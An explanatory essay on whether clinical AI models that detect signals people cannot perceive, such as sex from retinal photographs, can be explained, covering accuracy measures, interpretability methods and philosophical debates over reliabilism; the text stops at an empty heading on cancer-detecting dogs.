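# Explaining clinical AI models that detect patterns humans cannot perceive

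## What it means for a clinical model to see what people cannot

Some machine-learning models in medicine use a scan, photograph or recording to predict facts about a patient that trained clinicians cannot find in it. The standard example is predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Neural networks do this well. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier perceptual tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance. Science News' *AI could take medical imaging to the next level* describes models that estimate cardiovascular and metabolic health from ordinary chest X-rays. Researchers have trained other models to predict race from X-rays and sudden cardiac death from an ordinary electrocardiogram. An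 imperceptible signal is information of this sort, which predicts a diagnosis or outcome but which trained clinicians do not see. It is an open question whether anyone can explain a model that uses such signals in terms people understand and, if not, whether good test results are reason enough to use it.

In 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* that their networks could predict a patient's sex from a retinal photograph with an AUC of 0.97. (The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random woman above a random man; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They had trained the networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Their 2017 preprint gives the same AUC for both test sets, which had 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American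 eye-screening service. The training images came from the same two sources, so the test covered new patients but not a new setting. The networks also estimated age, with an average error of 3.26 years. The newer *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* reports a lower average error, 2.85 years, using a large pretrained network.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, showed that the result did not depend on expert engineers. Clinicians built their model on Google's automated training platform without writing code, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. The abstract gives 84,743 as the number of training photographs, but the paper's table lists that as the number of people, with 173,819 photographs between them. On a separate set of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell from 86.5%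 to 78.6%. Nearly all of the loss came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small central pit that gives sharp vision. The model was right on 69.4% of those 108 photographs and 85.4% of the other 144. Korot and colleagues take this as a hint that the fovea carries some of the signal. It may, but diseased eyes also differ in other ways from the mostly healthy UK Biobank eyes used for training, and networks often do worse on pictures unlike those they learned from.

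Doctors don't need a computer to find out a patient's sex, but having a model predict it is useful for research because the right answer is nearly always known, which is seldom true of a disease.

### Reading the accuracy figures

The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, but a clinic needs other measures to describe what happens once it picks a cut-off and acts on everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have, or go on to have, the condition.

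Korot and colleagues report a sensitivity of 88.8%, a specificity of 83.6% and a positive predictive value of 87.3% on their UK Biobank test set. These figures are consistent with each other if being female is treated as the "condition", since women made up 56% of that set. If a model had the same sensitivity and specificity for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, then among 10,000 people it would flag 89 of the 100 who are ill and about 1,624 of the 9,900 who are not. Its positive predictive value would be only about 5%, because the condition is so much rarer. A model can therefore have an impressive AUC for a rare outcome even when most of its flags are wrong.

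The AUC also depends on the population. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a mixed hospital population and reported an AUC of 0.80 for predicting sex, well below 0.97.

### How a model can outdo the clinicians

A network of this kind starts with random values for its adjustable parameters, 22 million of them in the Google model. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's output with the label, which is the answer the model should give, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection this way many times. No step depends on whether a person could see the feature that reduces the error.

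Whether a model can see what clinicians cannot depends on where its labels come from. If they come from clinicians' readings of the same images, the model can at best learn to agree with clinicians. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* criticizes much of the field on this point, arguing that training on clinical assessments limits a model to current clinical performance. A model trained on many readers can slightly exceed that limit by averaging out their individual errors, but it can't correct for a blindness they all share. If the Google team had used ophthalmologists' guesses about sex as labels, the network would have learned to reproduce guesses no better than chance. The team instead used recorded sex, which UK Biobank took from a central registry and some participants had corrected.

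Labels can also come from a blood test, the patient's own report, or what happened later. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business offers researchers collections of X-rays and heart traces labeled with the patient's outcome instead of a doctor's interpretation. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* used the worsening of arthritis over the next twelve months as its label. Two radiologists who tried to make the same prediction from the scans and clinical data scored AUCs of 0.58 and 0.60, and said that their choice was virtually random for most pairs of patients. Labels based on later outcomes let a model learn from scans even when experts can predict very little from them.

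Such labels don't guarantee that the model has found anything new. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone. SCORE, a European risk calculator that doctors already had, reached 0.72 on the same people, and adding the network's output to SCORE left the figure at 0.72. There were few events and the margins of error were wide, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but the results suggest that most of what the network found overlapped with facts a doctor could get by asking questions and taking measurements.

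An outside label also does not guarantee that the signal lies in the patient's body. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists ophthalmologists' guesses about the sex result, including that the network had picked up traces of mascara. Mascara would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to the anatomy or disease in question.

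### Three ways to miss a signal

The claim that clinicians "cannot perceive" a signal conflates at least three situations, and the prospects for explanation differ a good deal between them.

Sometimes the feature is plainly visible, but nobody has learned to notice it. Dieck and colleagues trained a network to identify a person's sex from retinal photographs with 82.9% accuracy, then looked through hundreds of photographs that it had classified correctly and with high scores. They found that the angle between certain blood vessels branching from the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, differs between men and women. Anyone can measure that angle with a protractor. Overlooked features like this are the easiest to explain, because people can see them once someone points them out. However, the vessel angle explained only a small part of the network's performance. When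 Dieck and colleagues taught it to volunteers in an online quiz, with 50 practice photographs, the average score was 54%.

In other cases people can see every feature a model uses, but have difficulty combining them. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 measurements of each retina, covering vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue at nine places. A regression formula weights them and produces a number between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). On average, women's discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc is greener. The formula reaches an AUC of about 0.80. People can check every term, but they can't do the sum in their heads. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning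 Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), cites the rule that a person can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. So the explanation can be written down, but a clinician who wants to use it will need a calculator or a shorter, less accurate formula.

The gap between 0.80 and 0.97 is hard to interpret. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that their 42 measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes, and they write that the features behind the networks' predictions "remain elusive". But some of the gap may come from the difference in data, since their formula was based on 1,653 eyes from one Japanese island and the Google model on about 1.8 million photographs from elsewhere.

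Then there are signals too faint or too spread out for any eye. An invented example shows how these can work. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each pixel's brightness varies between people in a bell curve, and in group A every pixel is brighter on average than in group B by 0.02 standard deviations. Suppose also that the pixels vary independently. When two bell curves have the same spread and their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, the gap between a random member of A and a random member of B has an average of $d$ and a spread of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the gap is positive, which is the AUC, is therefore

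$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. For one pixel $d = 0.02$, and the AUC is $\Phi(0.014)$, about 0.506. That is useless. Now add up all the pixels. The averages of the two sums differ by $10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$. The spread of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. That makes $d = 2$, and the AUC is $\Phi(1.41)$, about 0.92.

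(The formula holds up on real data. Yamashita and colleagues report average index values of 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women with a spread of 0.23, which makes $d$ about 1.26 and predicts an AUC of 0.81, close to the 0.80 they measured.)

Real pixels are correlated, because neighbours show the same vessel and a brighter flash brightens the whole image. If every pair of pixels had a correlation of just 0.01, the spread of the sum would rise from 100 to about 1,005, and the AUC would fall to about 0.56 and stay there however many pixels were added. A model can sometimes recover this loss. For example, if half the pixels are brighter in group A and half are darker, subtracting one half from the other cancels the shared brightness and brings the AUC back to about 0.92. Much of training consists of learning which parts of an image to contrast with each other.

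A model needs many images to find that out. In the independent-pixel example, suppose the model estimates each pixel's difference from training images and uses the estimates as weights. With 1,000 images per group, the typical error in each estimate is about 0.045, more than twice the true difference, and the model reaches an AUC of about 0.72. With 85,000 per group, it reaches 0.915. Delavari and colleagues tabulate the retinal studies by size and show a similar pattern. Four results from training sets of roughly 1,700 to 3,300 photographs lie between 0.60 and 0.75, while the two studies with over 100,000 reach 0.93 and 0.97. The pixel example is made up, so the closeness of its numbers to these results is a coincidence. A complicated combination of visible features would also take many images to learn, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the retinal signal is faint.

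Korot and colleagues ran their model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it still got 77.0% right. They suggest that it used variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. It may also have used broad colour or the course of a large vessel, which a poor photograph can preserve. The Google team made heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image a method rates as important. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted no particular feature, and the team concluded that the signal might be diffuse. But their model predicted body mass index poorly, accounting for only 13% of the variation, and a vague map may reflect a weak model as easily as a diffuse signal. The retina probably holds signals of all three sorts, but these studies do not establish the proportions.

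### What an explanation may deliver

People who ask for an explanation of such a model may want to know where the signal is, what it looks like, why it is associated with the disease, or why the model flagged a particular patient. An explanation method can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output. When three ophthalmologists judged 100 of the Google team's maps for sex, without knowing what the maps were for, they agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% and the vessels in 71%. Dieck and colleagues instead slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's output changed. The disc mattered in about 80% of their 120 maps, and the centre of the macula, the area around the fovea, in about half. These maps helped them towards the vessel angle, but they do not show whether the network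 uses the disc's shape, colour, size or something else. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own maps. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

A counterfactual image can help show what a signal looks like. It is a realistic version of the original picture, altered so that the model's output changes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes software that alters a patient's retinal photograph to show more or fewer signs of diabetic eye disease. Clinicians already know those signs, so they can judge whether the alterations make sense. Comparing the original and altered images might also clearly reveal a feature people had overlooked. But in the pixel example, moving a picture from one group's average to the other's shifts each pixel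 by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so the two pictures would look identical unless the software exaggerated the change.

Studying a model alone cannot establish why a signal is associated with a disease or with sex. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. One of the two X chromosomes in each cell of a woman's body is inactive, and Dieck and colleagues tested whether this leaves a pattern in the light-sensing cells that the network could detect. If it did, people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, should lack the pattern. The network classified 33 of 36 such people as female, so the team dropped the idea. The vessel angles have a better candidate explanation. An earlier imaging study found that women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together.

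How well a result can be explained to an individual patient depends largely on the kind of signal. With a formula like the 42-measurement index, one can list the terms that pushed a woman's score towards the masculine end. In the pixel example, such a list would not be useful. A typical member of group A has about 5,040 of the 10,000 pixels on the bright side of the midpoint, and a typical member of group B has about 4,960. The only explanation for a typical patient in group A is that their picture has about 80 more bright pixels than a typical one from group B, scattered over the whole picture, none of which mattered by itself.

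### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can follow

Rudin's paper is the usual reference for the distinction between post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a model's output after the fact. An inherently interpretable model is one whose makers have restricted its form so that people can follow the computation itself. The retinal index is inherently interpretable if we accept that people can follow a computation with 42 terms.

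Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not accurately describe what the model used. Rudin argues that they cannot be perfectly faithful, since an explanation that matched the model completely would make the original model unnecessary. The retinal studies show how wide the gap can be, because their heat maps came from related models rather than the ones whose accuracy was publicised. The Google team made its maps with separate, smaller and less powerful networks trained only for that purpose, not with the network that scored 0.97. Korot and colleagues drew theirs from a version of their model optimised for small devices.

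An explanation of a model can predict its outputs fairly well and still be wrong about how it works. Rudin illustrates this with an example from criminal justice, and Yamashita and colleagues' data contain a medical one. Smokers had a more masculine index than non-smokers (0.39 against 0.57), so a second model trained to predict the index from patients' habits would rely on smoking and do reasonably well. Yet smoking is not among the 42 measurements used to compute the index, and within each sex smokers and non-smokers scored about the same. The association arose because 69.5% of the men smoked, compared with 15.1% of the women.

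The definition of an intrinsically interpretable model is not entirely settled. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review of the field, includes models with built-in attention weights, numbers that set how much each region or type of scan contributes. That seems generous by Rudin's standard. Unlike a map from a separate network, these weights are part of the model's computation, but they show only where the signal is, not what the model does with it.

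## The arguments over explanation and proven accuracy

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether a clinic may use a model whose computation nobody can follow. Some hold that good results in proper tests are enough, while others hold that patients, doctors or developers would lose something that testing cannot replace. Both camps mostly write about opaque models in general, and many of their examples involve findings a clinician could check by looking. Several of their arguments lead to different conclusions when the clinician cannot see the feature the model detects.

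### Proven accuracy and the lithium comparison

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for testing in 2019. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), classes his position as reliabilism, the view that trust in a result is justified when the process that produced it is reliably right. London's argument has three premises:

1. Medicine has effective treatments whose mechanism is unknown, or was unknown for decades.
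2. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is better evidence that something works than a theory of why it works.
3. An opaque model that has done well in such testing is in the same position as one of these treatments.

He concludes that doctors may use such a model for the task on which researchers tested it, preferably in a randomised trial, even if no one can explain its outputs.

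History supports the claims about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone worked out how it acts, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without knowing exactly why it helps. Theory has also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed they were wrong.

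The claim that models resemble drugs is weaker. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but she knows why she is giving it to this patient, who has unstable moods and resembles the people in the trials. If she follows an opaque model, she does not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Developers can remove part of this difference by publishing whom they tested the model on and how often it was right, which lets the doctor compare her patient with those people, much as she would for a drug. But although she can confirm for herself that a patient has unstable moods, she can't confirm that a heart trace contains a signal nobody can see.

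One compromise would let doctors use opaque models only where they can check the answer independently. When humans cannot perceive the signal a model detects, whether doctors can check its answer depends on what it predicts. Another test, such as an ultrasound scan, may confirm or rule out a condition the patient has now, but doctors cannot yet check a prediction that the patient will die within the next year.

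Grote objects to the drug comparison for a different reason. He argues that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to similar patients elsewhere (though he notes that philosophers dispute how far), whereas a model can lose accuracy when it moves to another hospital in the same city. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that did better than expert ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Staff can notice a failure like that. But if a new camera left the photographs looking normal while altering a signal that no clinician can see, the model would keep producing scores, and nobody looking at the photographs would have reason to doubt them.

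*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the drug comparison is misguided. It points out that medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. The paper adds that trials are slow and expensive and that most drugs fail in them, so developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. That might work well for a model that relies on text printed on the scan. It works badly for imperceptible signals, because a model that has found something new will often look implausible. Ophthalmologists could not explain why a retinal photograph should reveal a patient's sex, so developers using this test could have discarded a model that was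 right.

### What makes a process reliable

In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a more detailed position, computational reliabilism. Ganapini, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), summarises their argument that researchers are justified in believing a model's results if the model is correct most of the time. Researchers can establish this without following the computation, so they can be justified in believing even a model that no human could examine step by step. Grote lists the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Jongsma ask for: validation, tests of robustness, a record of the system's successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. An explanation of the model may add to this evidence, but they don't think it would be enough by itself.

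Their conclusion is about belief, and they are more cautious about action. As Ganapini explains, they think a doctor should not follow even a reliable model blindly, but should interpret its recommendations in light of what she knows about the patient.

Grote finds the conditions too vague to apply. He also objects to the formal definition, under which a reliable model is more likely to be right than an unreliable one. If the previous model was poor, a slightly better one would count as reliable.

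Some of this evidence is weak when humans can't perceive the signal. Experts can still contribute what they know about the disease and the cameras, but they can't compare the model's answer with what they see. A newly discovered signal also has no record of use. Trust in the model must therefore rest mostly on validation and robustness tests, but a model can be much less reliable for one group of patients than for another. Korot and colleagues' model was much less accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea than on other eyes. They could separate the two groups because they suspected that the fovea mattered. If nobody knows what the signal is, researchers don't know which differences between patients to test for, and the model's overall accuracy may not apply to the patient in the clinic.

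### Explanations added afterwards

Two groups, one led by Boris Babic and the other by Marzyeh Ghassemi, published well-known criticisms of post-hoc explanations in 2021. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the critics' argument before answering it. The critics argue that a post-hoc explanation only approximates what the model did, and that even a perfect account of how the model reached its output would not show that the output is true. They conclude that these explanations make doctors feel they understand the model when they do not, which Babic and colleagues call "fool's gold", and may make doctors less careful. According to Grote, Babic and colleagues want health professionals to focus on whether the model is safe and effective. Rudin shares these doubts about post-hoc explanations but concludes that developers should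 replace the opaque model with an inherently interpretable one.

Ghassemi and colleagues distinguish between explaining a model's general behaviour, which they think can be useful, and explaining its output for one patient. With the latter, users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. A doctor knows what blood glucose is and can judge whether it should matter for a patient when a method picks it out as important, but if a method highlights the area around a kidney, she doesn't know whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

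The reply defends explanations of models that use health records, but it concedes most of the cases relevant here, since imperceptible signals are typically found in images and traces. In the kidney example, the doctor can at least guess what the model recognised. She can't do that with an imperceptible signal, so Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is strongest there.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and explanations can help people predict how a system's output will change when its input changes. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model's output came with a heat map. But radiologists can see lung lesions, so they can look where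 the heat map points and decide for themselves whether a lesion is there. If the model had detected a pattern they couldn't see, they could not use the map to catch a mistake.

The point about prediction is stronger. It is useful for a doctor to know that a model's scores rise when the image is blurred, whether or not she can see the signal. Hatherley and colleagues call this kind of knowledge functional understanding.

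### The standard for doctors' own explanations

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold machines to a standard that doctors don't meet. Experts' explanations often do not match the mental processes behind their judgements, but others rely on these explanations anyway. Kempt and colleagues likewise propose judging medical AI by the standard that applies to doctors' explanations. Grote notes a reply from Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argue that technical systems fail because of choices people made in designing them, so people need to be able to examine those choices.

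A different reply, which seems stronger when the signal is imperceptible, is that a doctor's explanation gives other people something to check, whether or not it is faithful to her thinking. Suppose a radiologist says that she diagnosed a tumour because of a shadow with a ragged edge. She may be wrong about how she reached the diagnosis, but a colleague can look at the shadow and form an opinion. When a model relies on a signal that people cannot perceive, colleagues cannot check it this way, even if the model's explanation is perfectly faithful. Applying the same standard to doctors and machines therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the machine here.

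Kempt and Saskia Nagel have also proposed treating a model as a second opinion. If it contradicts the doctor, another practitioner should resolve the disagreement. In *Critical Engagement* (2025), Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu quote Kempt and Nagel's worry that with an unexplained output "a disagreement is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Another practitioner may not help either if the signal is imperceptible. She will not see it, and her agreement with the first doctor will add little evidence because both missed it for the same reason.

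### Models that people can follow

Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models rests partly on her criticism of post-hoc explanations and partly on her view that careful developers, with good data and the right variables, can often make an interpretable model about as accurate as an opaque one. If so, hospitals would lose little accuracy by insisting on models that people can inspect, and they would gain a way to find errors.

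Grote finds this doubtful for medical images if "interpretable" means a short formula or a decision tree. He sees more promise in hybrids, which combine a neural network with parts that people can follow. His main example is a model that Alina Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to judge whether masses in mammograms are cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of the masses in some of the training images, and the model compares each new mass with typical examples it has learned. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the model's was about seven points lower. Grote questions how far this approach extends to areas where medical knowledge is lagging. It can't be applied to an imperceptible signal, because radiologists can't mark the edges of something they can't see.

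Another design he discusses does not need named features. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and combines the scores linearly. It came close to the best networks of the time on a standard test with everyday photographs. A map of its patch scores accurately shows what each patch contributed, because the model used those scores, but it doesn't identify what is in the patches. A network of this kind might also miss signals that depend on how distant parts of the picture relate, such as the angle between two long blood vessels.

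The invented picture described earlier has 10,000 independent pixels, each very slightly brighter on average in group A than in group B. The best model for it adds up the pixels and compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone can inspect this whole computation, but it involves no feature that a clinician could name. If the total averages 0 in group B and 200 in group A, with a standard deviation of 100 in both, a model with a cut-off of 100 classifies 84% of each group correctly.

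Now suppose that a hospital buys a camera that makes every pixel 0.02 standard deviations brighter, which is far too little for anyone to notice. Every total rises by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$$

and group B now averages 200, well above the cut-off. The share of group B that the model classifies correctly falls from 84% to 16%. Its AUC among patients photographed with the new camera is still 0.92, because all the totals went up by the same amount and the ranking did not change. A study that reported only the AUC would miss the problem entirely.

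Anyone who could read the formula could predict this failure before the camera arrived. So an interpretable model can be valuable even when its signal doesn't match any feature humans have named. It doesn't give clinicians a reason they could weigh when caring for a patient, but it is useful mainly to developers and auditors, who can check for weights where there shouldn't be any and work out which changes would disrupt its predictions.

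Developers can get some of this benefit from opaque models too. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) calls a model "interrogable" if people can probe its behaviour systematically even if they cannot read it. In this case, a developer would brighten the test images and watch the scores. But she would have to think of trying brightness, whereas the formula makes the weakness obvious.

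### What doctors owe patients

Jens Christian Bjerring, one of the defenders of post-hoc explanations, and Jacob Busch had earlier argued that opaque models threaten shared decisions. Patients are entitled to take part in decisions about their care, which requires understanding the reasons for a recommendation. They depend on their doctors to explain those reasons, and a doctor who follows an opaque model can't. Grote describes this worry as a return of paternalism, in which patients have to accept recommendations they can't question.

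The argument is strongest against models that recommend treatments. A model that ranks treatments may favour longer life over less suffering, when the patient might have chosen otherwise. Models that use signals humans cannot perceive mostly predict a diagnosis or a risk, which leaves the choice of treatment open. A woman who learns that 30 of every 100 people with her result have the disease can decide whether to have another scan without knowing what the model detected. Grote suggests that doctors give patients this kind of general information about a model instead of explanations of its individual outputs.

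She still wouldn't have an answer to "why me?", which matters a great deal to some patients. She also wouldn't know whether she could lower her risk, but she might not learn that from a readable model either. London stresses that these models learn associations, and a feature that predicts a disease may not cause it.

### Whether a clinician can engage with evidence she cannot see

Lim and colleagues are more concerned with what explanations do for doctors. They argue that a transparent model gives doctors reasons they can assess, and that doing so adds to their knowledge, maintains their skills and makes them less likely to accept wrong outputs, so patients get better care. They conclude that hospitals have some reason to prefer transparent models, but accept that an opaque model's greater accuracy could outweigh it. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends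 another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

They argue that she would face a dilemma if the model were opaque. She could keep to her own plan, which is probably worse for the patient if the model is more accurate than she is, or she could act against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

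The dilemma is milder for signals that humans cannot perceive. An ophthalmologist who finds nothing in a photograph has not concluded that the patient is healthy. If ophthalmologists do no better than chance at a task, their impressions of the photograph are not evidence against the model's prediction. The doctor's judgment can conflict with the prediction only when the doctor has other evidence, such as symptoms or a blood test.

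As an example of AI leading to new knowledge, Lim and colleagues also cite the finding that models can detect race from X-rays when trained professionals cannot. It is an odd example for them to use, because researchers learned that X-rays contain information about race from the accuracy of the models' predictions, not from inspecting a transparent model. They then found that body build, age and tissue density did not account for the predictions, and they could not identify a feature that did. The case suggests that people can learn something from an opaque model, though perhaps less than they would like.

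A more basic problem is that some accurate models may not be transparent enough to provide the benefits Lim and colleagues describe. They count a model as transparent only if a practitioner can, in practice, learn the parts of its decision process that matter to her. A list of 10,000 pixel weights would not meet that standard. Lim and colleagues take no position on whether developers can make the most accurate models meet it. That may be impossible if a signal is too faint and spread out.

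A clinician can still think critically about how much the output should change her mind. Mangalam and Kiyono imagine a system that gives a stable-looking patient a 73% chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. They say that a doctor who can't see why must either follow the system blindly or ignore it entirely. But doctors have another option, which they already use with laboratory tests. Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, and that the doctor had put her patient's chance at 5%. After a flag, the chance is

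$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.30$$

This doesn't require her to see the signal, but it assumes that the flag is independent of the evidence she has already used, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. If the model has mostly picked up the patient's age, which she has already taken into account, she would be counting age twice. This appears to be a real risk, because the network that Poplin and colleagues trained to predict heart attacks and strokes added nothing measurable to a standard risk calculator. A good explanation could reveal the overlap, and so could a study that recorded doctors' estimates alongside the model's outputs and then followed the patients. When the signal is imperceptible, a clinician can therefore critically assess the model's output and track record, but not the evidence behind the output.

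### Control and mechanism

Cinà and colleagues agree that developers should test models thoroughly, but they call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that testing alone can't prevent a loss of control. Hospitals can adopt an AI system very quickly and use it on many people. The system may be biased against some groups, rely on coincidences in its training data, or become unreliable when the incoming data change. Trials can't anticipate all these problems, so people need some understanding of the system while it is in use.

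They don't define "loss of control" precisely, but the phrase seems to cover both unnoticed errors and doctors being reduced to carrying out a machine's instructions. The camera example shows that the worry about unnoticed errors is well founded. Part of their remedy is for individual clinicians to check the reasons behind predictions and report the ones that look wrong. Clinicians can do this when a prediction rests on glucose, but not when it rests on a signal they can't perceive. In that case, monitoring has to rely on patients' outcomes and on measurements of the incoming images. Explanations might still help the developers who do that monitoring.

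Mangalam and Kiyono are concerned about science as much as safety. A model may predict well because it captures a biological process, or because it exploits something like a hospital's coding habits. They argue that people can reliably tell which only if they understand the method, or at least know enough to ask good questions about it. Otherwise, medicine ends up using methods that predict well without learning anything from them.

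One of their own examples shows the limits of being able to read a formula. The QT interval on a heart trace shortens as the heart beats faster, so machines correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. At 100 beats a minute there are 0.6 seconds between beats, and a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 with Bazett's formula and 427 with Fridericia's. A common upper limit for men is 450, so a doctor would treat the interval as prolonged with Bazett's formula but not with Fridericia's. Any medical student can read both formulas, but she needs data from patients to know which correction is better.

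Researchers can also investigate mechanisms without deciphering a model's parameters. Dieck and colleagues ruled out one biological explanation of the sex signal by running their network on photographs of people with Turner syndrome. Deciphering the parameters would make it easier to think of such tests, but it isn't always necessary.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Experiments cannot settle the disputed premises that are about values, such as whether a patient has a right to a reason that would not change her decision, or how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model it can inspect. Many of the others are empirical. For signals humans cannot perceive, the most useful evidence on these would come from tasks on which unaided clinicians do no better than chance.

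| Disputed premise | Observation that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| A model that has done well in trials is as dependable elsewhere as a drug that has done so (London; Grote disagrees) | Run one unchanged model at many hospitals, and compare how much its accuracy varies with how much drug effects vary between sites |
| Interpretable models can match opaque ones (Rudin) | Train both kinds on the same images and compare them on patients from other hospitals |
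| Post-hoc explanations help doctors reject wrong outputs (Hatherley and colleagues; Babic and Ghassemi and their colleagues disagree) | Randomly assign doctors to see real explanations, meaningless ones or none, and count the wrong outputs they accept |
| Doctors who see a model's reasons become more skilled (Lim and colleagues) | Test doctors without the model after months of using a transparent or an opaque version |
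| Explanations expose failures that testing misses (Cinà and colleagues) | Plant a fault in a model, and see whether a team with explanations finds it sooner than a team that only tracks outcomes |
| People need to read a model to tell mechanism from coincidence (Mangalam and Kiyono) | Give researchers models that use either a known biological signal or a planted coincidence, and see whether those who can only probe the models tell them apart as well as those who can read them |
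| Patients can't share in a decision without the model's reasons (Bjerring and Busch) | Give some patients only the error rates and others the reasons as well, and compare how well they understand their options and whether their choices fit their own priorities |

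## What disease-detecting animals show about trusting a sense people lack

Trained animals are a closer analogy for opaque models than London's example of lithium. A dog that sniffs out cancer responds to something about an individual patient that people cannot perceive, much as a model does when it reads a scan. Researchers have run controlled trials of such dogs since at least 2004. The results range from near-perfect to no better than guessing, and much of the difference seems to come from test design.

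### The analogy as its proponents state it

In a 2024 essay, Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, compares trusting AI to trusting a dog. He uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, which means the perceptual world peculiar to a species. Ultraviolet and polarised light dominate a bee's world, and electric fish sense electric fields. People can't fully imagine these worlds, and Dreyer expects an AI system's to be stranger still, because its senses and intelligence have a different origin. A dog's owner doesn't know what the dog senses either, but learns to trust its expected behaviour. Dreyer thinks people may have to learn to trust AI in a similar way, and suggests judging systems by their outcomes in specific contexts.

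This is close to reliabilism, but its weakness is that it puts the owner's experience in place of a formal trial. An owner watches the dog all day and soon finds out when she has misjudged it. Clinic staff would learn very little from everyday familiarity with a model that predicts death within a year, because they have to wait a year to learn whether a flag was right and may see only a few such deaths.

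Lo, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *Can dogs sniff out cancer?*, more specifically compare training a dog to supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples). Trainers present samples from people with and without cancer and reward the dog for correct answers, whereas a computer would adjust a model's parameters. Dogs and models both do better on new cases if their training examples were varied, and both need testing on cases that weren't used in training. Lo and colleagues propose using dogs to select people for scans or laboratory tests, rather than relying on the dog alone, and warn that infections, diet, medicines and pollution also change people's scent.

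### Cancer-detecting dogs

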